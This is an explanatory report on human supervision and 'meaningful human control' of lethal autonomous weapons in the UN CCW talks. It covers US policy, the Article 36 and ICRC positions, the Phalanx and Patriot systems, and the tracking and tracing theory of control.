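# Human-on-the-loop supervision and meaningful human control in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

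## Supervised weapons and the UN forum that discusses them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can find and attack a target without further human help. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence; the US Navy has had automatic guns against incoming missiles since 1980. The newer prospect is mobile weapons that pick out people, vehicles or buildings in places where civilians live. Governments have discussed that prospect in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. They call the subject lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which roughly means weapons that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target without intervention by a human operator. The US Congressional Research Service points out that international forums have no agreed definition.

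Much of the argument concerns the role a person must play. One answer is supervision, in which the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. A rival answer, "meaningful human control", comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British NGO Article 36, which wanted more from the person than the ability to stop the weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of decisions that runs from finding a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a human approves the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a human watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets and no human can step in. If the operator falls asleep, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop keeps selecting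 and attacking targets.

US Air Force planners had written that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, before campaigners adopted the term. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and published on 19 November 2012, quoted the planners and defined weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop. The academic blog Duck of Minerva credited the report with distinguishing autonomous weapons from drones, whose crews decide when to fire, after critics had conflated the two. Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if supervision was so limited that the human on the loop made no practical difference. It wanted to ban these weapons along with those that have no supervisor at all.

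Two days later the US Department of Defense published *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, the first policy that any country had announced on such weapons. The directive has its own vocabulary and does not use the loop terms. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later reminded readers in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that US policy did not require a "human in the loop" and had never used the phrase.

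Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matches the Pentagon's terms to the "loop" terms. A "semi-autonomous" weapon has a human in the loop because it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in unaided once a person has chosen the target. A "human-supervised autonomous" weapon has a human on the loop because operators can intervene and end an engagement before damage reaches unacceptable levels. The term "autonomous weapon system" covers every weapon that can select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention, including supervised ones, so its use in an American document does not imply that a weapon is unsupervised.

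The directive also limited what supervised weapons could do without special permission. They could defend a manned base, ship, aircraft or vehicle against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle, and they could not select humans as targets. Other uses needed the approval of three of the department's most senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, widened the permission somewhat by letting supervised weapons also protect remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles and vessels, though still only against "materiel" targets (equipment). The 2023 text also renamed the category "operator-supervised". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the word "human" no longer appears before "operator",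 but the deletion changes little because an operator is still by definition a person. A larger revision may follow. A letter from the US senator Ruben Gallego, Gallego (2026), records that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the deadline as 90 days.

These categories describe the human's role more than the machine's sophistication, and one weapon can move between them with a change of mode. South Korea's army installed the SGR-1, a sentry robot, on the border with the North for testing in 2010. The robot detected people by heat and motion and waited for a soldier's command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according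 to Just Security, the company's chief executive described a stricter practice in 2023, in which the operator makes the final decision on each target.

The line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is also not always clear. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The commander seems to have selected a specific group of targets. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones search the area for single tanks. The 2023 directive counts a particular formation as a specific target group but does not count a model of tank as one. The scattered formation falls somewhere in between, so it is unclear whether the commander selected those tanks.

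Weapons that can attack without a human supervisor now exist. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although Israel's Harpy, which hunts for enemy radars and destroys them, arguably met the Pentagon's definition in the early 1990s. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that reportedly can find, choose and attack a target even when its radio link is jammed and no one can veto the attack.

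### A ship's gun and the time for a veto

The Phalanx is the standard example of a weapon with a human on the loop. It is a ship-mounted system that combines a radar with a six-barrelled 20mm gun to shoot down missiles and aircraft that are about to hit the ship. The gun fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute.

Years before an engagement, programmers write the criteria the Phalanx will use to separate threats from everything else in the air. At sea, the crew switches the gun to automatic when they judge that danger is near. From then on, the radar searches, the computer compares each detected object with the criteria, the mount tracks whatever matches, and the gun fires. The system then assesses whether the target is destroyed. Throughout, a crew member can press an abort button or switch the system off. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017), a commentary from an Australian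 policy institute, contrasts the Phalanx with the Patriot, a land-based anti-missile system that can select a target but by design does not engage until a human presses "Confirm".

The person with the abort button has only the time between detection and impact, which is the missile's distance divided by its speed. As an illustration not based on any particular missile or radar, a missile detected at 6 kilometres and flying at 300 metres a second takes 6,000 ÷ 300 = 20 seconds to arrive. That is enough time to look at a screen and ask a colleague a question. If five such missiles arrive together and one person must consider each in turn, that person has 4 seconds for each. At 700 metres a second, a single missile takes 6,000 ÷ 700, or under 9 seconds, to arrive, and five together leave less than 2 seconds for each.

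The supervisor has even less time than this, because the gun must open fire well before impact and does not wait for the supervisor to decide. Germany's Mantis, a land-based system built to protect camps in Afghanistan, can fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, so a supervisor may have only that long to stop the first shot, however slowly the target is moving. For the C-RAM, the version of the Phalanx that the US Army uses against rockets and mortar shells, the military writer Peter W. Singer put the time for an override at half a second. He added that few operators would challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Requiring approval would not by itself give operators more time. The operator of Israel's Iron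 Dome must give the command to fire, and must do so almost instantly for the interceptor to be of any use.

Engineers had good reason to automate the Phalanx, because people are too slow for the job and a crew that deliberates for 20 seconds may lose the ship. People exercise most of their control over the gun when they write the criteria and when they decide to switch it on in a particular place for a particular length of time. Article 36 reported that the usual argument for the lawfulness of such weapons similarly rests on the operator understanding what the sensors respond to and controlling where and when they run. The veto is therefore mainly a guard against gross error, and works best when somebody already knows of a danger, such as a friendly helicopter about to cross the gun's field of fire.

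Campaigners for a ban have mostly not sought to include these guns. Human Rights Watch preferred to call them "automatic", arguing that they run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, and did not count them among the weapons it wanted prohibited. For combat, an empty stretch of sea with a missile approaching is a highly structured environment.

### What the law requires of an attacker

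The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), applies to an attack whatever the weapon. An attacker must follow three rules in particular:

- **Distinction**: direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality**: do not attack if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
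- **Precautions**: do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and call the attack off if the target proves not to be a military one or the harm would be excessive.

These rules are seldom difficult to apply to a gun shooting at missiles over open water, because an incoming missile is a military object and usually nobody is underneath it. Firing the same gun over a town raises a question of proportionality, because fragments from a successful interception can kill people on the ground.

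Weapons that select human targets in a street raise different problems. Human Rights Watch argued that a soldier tells a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter by grasping what each intends, and that a robot could not do this. That claim was about technology and may become outdated. Better sensors will not resolve the difficulty with proportionality, however, because people disagree about what counts as excessive. Article 36 observed that nobody can state where the tipping point between civilian harm and military advantage lies, and that legal scholars and state institutions disagree even about what belongs on each side of the balance.

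The duty of precaution bears most directly on supervision, since an attack can be called off only if someone, or something, notices the mistake in time. But the duty sets no time limit, and none of the three rules expressly requires that a human be the one to notice. Article 36, which thought autonomous attacks hard to reconcile with the law, conceded that existing rules neither explicitly prohibit them nor explicitly require human control over each attack. Governments that want such a requirement need a forum in which to write it.

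### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The forum they chose, the CCW, dates from 1980. Any state may join, and 117 had done so by November 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. Its parties include the states whose weapons programmes matter most. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on that year's meeting of the parties lists China, India, Israel, Russia, Turkey, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States among those present. Some states outside the treaty sent observers. The International Committee of the Red Cross and several NGOs, including Article 36, also took part, but only the parties make decisions.

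The convention is largely a framework, and the restrictions on weapons are in its annexed protocols, each of which deals with one kind of weapon or hazard. One covers mines and booby traps, another covers unexploded munitions left behind by war, and a 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind. Each protocol binds only the states that have joined it. Rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol.

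The parties to the CCW adopt protocols by consensus, not by vote, so a single objecting state can block one. They applied the same rule when choosing a chairperson for their 2025 meeting, using a written "silence procedure" in which a proposal stands unless somebody objects before the deadline. A state that dislikes a draft protocol can therefore decline to join it, as with any treaty, or prevent all the others from adopting it under the CCW. Diplomats who want a result have to write a text that the most reluctant government will not block. In return, the reluctant governments, which tend to be the ones with the weapons, take part in the talks.

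Autonomous weapons reached this forum quickly. In April 2013 a coalition of NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and in May Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria. By November the parties to the CCW had agreed to hold a meeting of experts. The mandate, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces, told the chairperson to convene an informal meeting "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS. It did not extend to negotiating a protocol, so a cautious state could agree to it with little risk.

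The experts met in May 2014 and again in 2015 and 2016, and reported to the parties each time. At the end of 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference, a larger meeting that reviews the whole treaty, made the work more formal by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is "open-ended", so every party may take part, and states outside the treaty, international organisations and NGOs may attend. It also works by consensus. The GGE first met from 13 to 17 November 2017. This was governments' fourth meeting on autonomous weapons under the CCW, and The Strategist reported that week that many of them were still asking for a clear definition of the weapons they were being invited to ban.

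## Is supervision enough? The positions of states, Article 36 and the Red Cross

The United States does not always require a supervisor who can stop an autonomous weapon. Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want people to be able to step in, at least during longer attacks, but do not think this is enough on its own. Much of the dispute is therefore about what else people must know and decide, and when.

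### Flexible judgment under existing law

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense kept this phrase when it revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023 and did not set a minimum level for every weapon. Some of the directive's other requirements are firmer. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. The controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and how to switch functions on and off.

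The American delegation explained the word "appropriate" in a working paper on human-machine interaction that it gave the GGE in August 2018. It argued that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between the functions of one weapon. It also separated judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator may have complete manual control but exercise almost no judgment, for instance if they press a button by reflex whenever the computer recommends a strike. Someone who launches a missile that steers itself may still have thought hard about whether to fire it.

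Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gives examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* of where that thinking takes place. Commanders authorise the Phalanx gun to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic. He then imagines a missile for air combat in a place without reliable communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which turns on its seeker, finds a target with a computer-vision algorithm and destroys it. Nobody can override the missile after launch, so the human is out of the loop, yet Horowitz counts two human judgments, the commander's and the operator's. He compares the missile with the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and sees a smarter seeker as the only difference. He finds an autonomous tank a harder case, because it could encounter so many kinds of object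 and situation that it would probably need close oversight and narrow missions.

The missile is hard to reconcile with another part of the directive, which repeats the department's principle that its AI systems should have the ability to disengage or deactivate if they show unintended behaviour. The principle does not require a person to do this, so a missile that detects a fault and disengages by itself might satisfy it.

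There are good practical arguments for this flexibility. Lightly supervised guns already react faster than a crew could, and Horowitz notes that the US Navy has recently used the Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. A rule requiring a live veto would exclude weapons from places where the enemy jams radio links, which is where militaries most want autonomy. American officials also say that manual control can make a weapon less accurate. A homing weapon corrects its course continually, while a person steering by hand reacts more slowly and may be tired or afraid. These arguments are strongest for defence against missiles, and success there is weak evidence about weapons that search a town for people. Even in missile defence, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

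Russia wants to leave more of the question to individual states. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records the Russian delegate as saying that existing law fully applies and that there is no convincing argument for further restrictions. The delegate accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted states to decide its "specific forms and methods". This leaves other governments little ground for complaint, because a state can describe whatever it already does as its chosen form of control. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The American delegation took a middle course, asking for more joint work on how existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges about how each state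 carries them out.

The American standard is a department's policy, which a later administration can rewrite. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive and required annual reviews of it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would make the phrase harder to remove, but would not by itself settle what level is appropriate.

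### How Article 36 turned a promise into a proposed duty

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

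The minister and the ministry could both be right only if "human control" meant very little. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control that doesn't specify the kind of control might cover a fully autonomous weapon. In its April 2013 paper, the organisation welcomed the promise and asked the government to tighten it, arguing that control should be meaningful, that it should apply to each individual attack, and that international law should require it.

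The NGO also listed the requirements for such control. The operator and the planners need to know about the target area, the mission's aims, why an object has been identified as a target, and the immediate and longer-term effects of striking it. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need timely deliberation.

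Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, developed the idea in a background paper for the CCW's meeting of experts in April 2016. He started from the widely shared view that a machine should not apply force without any human control. He added that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates, without being clearly aware of what is going on, does not substantively control the attack.

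An operator who approves forty targets an hour from a list, without knowing why the software chose them, is in the loop. That operator still has less influence on what happens than a ship's crew who are only on the loop but study an empty stretch of sea before switching their gun to automatic. In 2018 the American delegation used almost the same example, a person pressing a button reflexively, to argue that control over a weapon is the wrong thing to ask for. Moyes took the example to show instead that control requires understanding.

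Moyes divided control into four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users;
- accurate information about the outcome the commander wants, the technology, and the place where it will operate;
- timely human judgment and action, with a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability, which should extend beyond the commander to the people who produce and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

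Time and area affect most of these elements. Moyes reasoned that, in equally complex environments, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, and its user has less control. People enter and leave the area, and the commander's aims may change. But a large area of sea can be easier to understand than a small area of land. He thought a weapon that operates for a long time might need a way for a human to stop it. He did not clearly demand a usable veto in every attack, so a brief attack in a well-understood place might meet his standard without one.

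### The Red Cross's bans and limits

The ICRC, a humanitarian organisation that works to develop and promote IHL, has concentrated on what the weapon may do. Its basic concern, set out in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that users of such a weapon likely will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The user supplies a general description of a target, and something in the surroundings that matches it triggers the attack.

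In its position of May 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wanted a ban on those designed or used to apply force against people. For the rest it proposed a combination of limits:

- on targets, for example allowing only objects that are military by nature;
- on the duration, area and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgment and control over a specific attack;
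- on situations, for example allowing use only where no civilians are present;
- on how people and machines work together, with effective supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

Supervision is only one of these safeguards, and the others make up for some of its weakness. Little depends on whether a sailor can stop a gun within a few seconds if the gun fires only at missiles, over empty water, during a short period of danger. The Phalanx could probably meet all four kinds of limit at sea, but it would have more trouble meeting them in a town.

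The ICRC repeated its call for both bans in August 2026, according to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026). By then the GGE had a draft that contained neither a ban on targeting people nor the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepted the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for both additions. The proposed ban on targeting people covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that closely resembles the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

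The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Besides civilians, such a weapon would have to spare soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC also feared that armed groups or criminals would acquire these weapons, and that police forces would adopt them although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

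The restriction on objects addresses a different problem, which is that some objects are lawful targets only temporarily. A tank or a military radar is military by nature and remains so. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon finds it. The restriction would have a military drawback, since an army fighting insurgents in ordinary pickup trucks could seldom use autonomous weapons against them. A ban on targeting people would not protect the crew inside a tank. The ICRC's proposals would reduce mistakes about who or what is a lawful target, but would still let people use autonomous weapons to kill lawful targets in many circumstances.

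On 18 November 2026 the ICRC urged states to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", a phrase from the full title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Two days later it renewed its call for legally binding rules and regretted that the Review Conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them (ICRC, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

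### What a veto is worth

A supervisor with half a second to object cannot judge the shot, but a veto that comes too late to stop the first shot may still prevent later ones. Such a veto is better described as a safety device than as control over each attack. It is more useful when one activation can lead to many attacks.

Supervision also matters more when the situation can change after launch. A ship's crew can expect little to change in the five minutes after they switch their gun on, but a commander who sends a drone to search a town for an hour cannot know who will be in the street 40 minutes later. Supervision is most necessary in this second case but also most likely to fail, because somebody would have to keep watching, with enough information to recognise a mistake and a radio link that survives jamming.

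Horowitz objects that many existing precision-guided weapons do not get the supervision that "meaningful human control" seems to imply, and that unguided weapons get even less. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but the gunner has chosen where it will land, within a margin of error, and knows roughly when. The commander of an autonomous weapon may have chosen only a type of target and an area to search. A veto can partly make up for that missing knowledge, so it is less necessary when the user knows at launch nearly everything that matters. That is true of Horowitz's missile if it searches briefly in a sky where only enemy aircraft are flying, but not of the drone over the town.

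### Control of each attack or of the whole process

Horowitz would drop the language of humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop because it suggests continuous oversight of each engagement and confuses an operator's decision about a particular target with a commander's decision about a mission. Heather Roff, a political scientist who worked with Moyes on meaningful human control, had likewise argued that "the loop" confuses the debate. The term does not specify whether a person chooses the area, the time, the type of target or the individual object, so "on the loop" could describe someone who made all of these choices or none of them.

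Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how armed forces select targets, questioned the focus on the operator. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she described how, in a modern air campaign, commanders set objectives, analysts develop targets, and specialists choose weapons and estimate the damage before a crew flies the mission. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target and relies on what others have found out. Ekelhof argued that control is spread over this whole targeting process rather than held entirely by the person who releases the weapon.

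Her account supports the American view that people can exercise judgment before launch. It also fits much of what Article 36 asked for. In its 2013 paper, the NGO called for information for planners as well as operators, and Moyes accepted in 2016 that the knowledge might come from a wide system of people and machines. But he insisted that this knowledge must come together at some point in an informed human judgment about the attack. Otherwise, each person in a long chain can assume that somebody else has checked the target.

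Moyes based this requirement on the structure of the law. He argued that IHL addresses people, and that a machine reacting to the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is not applying the law. The people who plan or decide on an attack also have duties of proportionality and precaution for each attack. A machine therefore may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment.

The weak point is that the law does not define how large a single attack can be. A commander could order a swarm to destroy every tank in a province over a month and call this one attack. One decision would formally cover it, although the commander could not have assessed most of the places where the swarm would strike. Moyes feared that autonomy would stretch the concept of an attack in this way. He thought national reviews of new weapons would not prevent it, because the weapons would be eroding the test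 that the reviewers apply.

The American directive also limits time and area, but the limits depend on what the commander and operator intend. A month-long hunt across a province could satisfy that clause if they intended it, though the rest of the directive and the law of war would still apply. Article 36 and the ICRC want a standard that could rule the commander's plan too broad. This disagreement is more basic than the one about timing, because both organisations accept that people exercise much of their control before the weapon is activated.

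### Whether "meaningful" is too vague

Critics complain that nobody has defined "meaningful". Moyes replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until states agreed on what human control must include. In his view, the word mainly signals that states still have to reach that agreement. He preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" partly because it is general and does not depend on context. The American delegation in 2018 saw dependence on context as the main advantage of "appropriate".

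The phrase "meaningful human control" has probably spread partly because it is vague. Moyes reported that states had used it at the CCW and AI researchers in an open letter. Horowitz recalls that even a senior US Air Force official once used it, despite the American government's consistent opposition to the phrase. But a government can adopt vague words without changing its weapons. In 2013 British ministers promised human control, while the doctrine note left room for attacks without it. The ICRC's limits would be harder to evade, because investigators could establish that a weapon had targeted a person, or had searched for longer than the rules allowed, without first agreeing on what "meaningful" means.

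Campaigners have tried to define meaningful human control more precisely. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Article 36 helped to found, said that a key component was an adequate understanding of a system's effects in its context of use, but "adequate" also needs a definition. Moyes had acknowledged that each of his elements would need a test for what is sufficient, and left open how much information, predictability or time a commander must have.

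## Tracking and tracing: a philosophical definition of meaningful human control

Moyes left open how much information, predictability or time a commander must have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that such details are hard to settle without a theory of control. They drew their theory from the debate on free will and turned it into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Roughly, tracking requires the weapon to respond to the right human reasons, and tracing requires its behaviour to lead back to a person who understands it and can answer for it.

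### From one mind to a weapon system

The definition starts from a theory of responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. They held that a person is responsible for an act if they have "guidance control" over it, even if they did not choose all of its causes. Guidance control has two parts.

The first part is that the mechanism behind the act must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it must allow the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and lead them to do so. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in the street needing help may know that they ought to go out, but the phobia stops them. The second part is that the mechanism must be the person's own. The person must accept that their decisions affect the world and that others may hold them to account for those decisions. Someone who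 settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but those reasons are somebody else's.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about individual minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed the idea that human decision-making can extend into tools, and treated an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, which includes the operators, the software and the sensors. They also thought a suitable system of social and legal rules was necessary, because it sets out who has which duties.

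They used Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to define responsiveness for such a mechanism. In that theory, people know something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. Likewise, a targeting system that reports whether children are present must be right not only in the actual case but also in cases that did not arise. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures but would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

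The **tracking condition** requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software separate the human from the effects. The system must respond to the facts as well as the reasons. If the people in a building turn out to be fighters carrying explosives rather than children, the commander's reasons may change, and the system must be able to change its behaviour accordingly.

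Tracing comes from a familiar argument about drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink earlier, knowing that they would drive. The **tracing condition** extends this to many people and machines. At least one human involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, two things:

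- the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it;
- that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward that person because of how the system affects the world and the role the person occupies.

The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Then nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well.

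### Why a human on the loop is neither enough nor always necessary

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like Moyes, deny that having a human in or on the loop is enough for meaningful human control. In their terms, a veto contributes to tracking only if the supervisor has the information, time and understanding to use it for a good reason.

The 2018 paper also denies that a human must always be present at the moment of attack. Critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro had argued that a human must decide, shortly before each attack, to start it. Mark Roorda replied that commanders could keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures, even if no operator took part in the final stage. The paper accepts Roorda's general point that a human can have control without being close to the attack in space or time.

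Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that existing procedures would be enough. They cited the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether civilians were likely to be present, whether the weapon could comply with the law there, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general who signs the order without being able to judge these matters has formal responsibility but does not satisfy the tracing condition. The two philosophers also agreed with the critics that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they could start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings.

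Changing a machine's surroundings can sometimes keep it under human control without improving the machine itself. The paper suggests that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if it had a separate lane. The Phalanx has a similar advantage when it operates over an empty sea.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only after a human presses "Confirm", but *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system intermittently since the late 1970s.

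The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The Tornado did not answer the system's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its transponder had lost power. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without its own direct link to battalion headquarters. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a think tank report, says the battery was in semi-automatic mode, in which a human had to approve the shot and was therefore in the loop.

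The second was a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had put their launchers on standby so that they could check again before any shot, but according to Hawley the batteries remained in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired, and the interceptor, finding no ballistic missile, homed in on the jet.

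US Central Command gave a different version in a summary covered by The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that version, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile and became more confident because their reports agreed. The centre then ordered two missiles launched. The two versions conflict on whether anyone intended to fire, and neither includes the time available for the decision.

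Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss these shootings, so the verdicts here are this report's own application of their conditions. The Tornado battery failed the tracking condition. The relevant reasons were to destroy incoming weapons and to spare allied aircraft, but the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, to cover the many types in use around the world. A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder could match them by descending towards its base. Like the snow in the wolf pictures, the flight profile was an unreliable sign of what the computer had to identify. The crew might have corrected the error, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The ministry's board of inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

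The tracking failure in the F/A-18 case is even plainer if Hawley is right, because the system fired when the responsible officer wanted only to get ready. In Central Command's version, the system followed an order, but the people and machines together still failed to track the fact that the object was a friendly jet.

Tracing is harder to judge. In Hawley's account, the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado did not understand how easily the computer could be wrong. Others understood the danger, including Hawley, who had warned developers in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises. Senior officers were arguably "in the position to understand"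 these limits, and on a lenient reading that is enough for tracing. On a stricter reading, which fits the paper's requirement that commanders have a sound grasp of their weapons, both batteries failed.

Supervision had some value. CNAS points out that people could halt the system after each error, whereas a Patriot that nobody could stop might have repeated the Tornado mistake many times. Hawley is less hopeful about preventing the first error, because he considers humans "very poor" at monitoring an automated system for long periods and intervening at the right moment. He still supports automatic fire against large missile attacks that would overwhelm a crew.

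### Whose reasons, and how to check

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons the system must respond to. They may be those of an operator, a designer, a legislator or somebody else, so the system need not always follow the operator. This is a problem when these people disagree. If a commander orders a strike that the law forbids, a weapon that obeys is responding to the commander's reasons but not to the legislator's.

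Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their account cannot settle such conflicts without a further judgment about which norms matter. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. They conclude that the weapon satisfies both conditions, because it serves the commander's (wrong) reasons and the commander is clearly culpable. But elsewhere they criticise existing robots for failing to track the reasoning that international law requires. Both claims can be true only if the relevant reasons change from case to case, which leaves a government considerable room to count as relevant whichever reasons its weapons already follow.

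Counting only good reasons is one way to narrow that room. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the account to AI agents, relays an argument that the reasons must be normative, meaning that they justify an action and don't just motivate the person in charge. The unlawful attack would then fail the tracking condition. The paper also notes that a system can track nearby reasons perfectly but fail to track more distant ones. For example, a drone might follow its operator's every instruction but ignore a government restriction.

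Verification is a separate problem, because tracking concerns what a system would do in situations that have not occurred. The paper allows for a "reasonable threshold" of reliability but does not set one. The Patriot gives an idea of how high it might have to be. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, which makes about 2.5 million possible pairings of a flight with a unit. If one pairing in a million led to a mistaken shot, two or three aircraft would be lost. Engineers would need about 3 million independent trials without an error to show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate was below one in a million. The trials would also have to resemble wartime conditions. The best reply is probably that confining the weapon to simpler surroundings reduces the number of situations to test.

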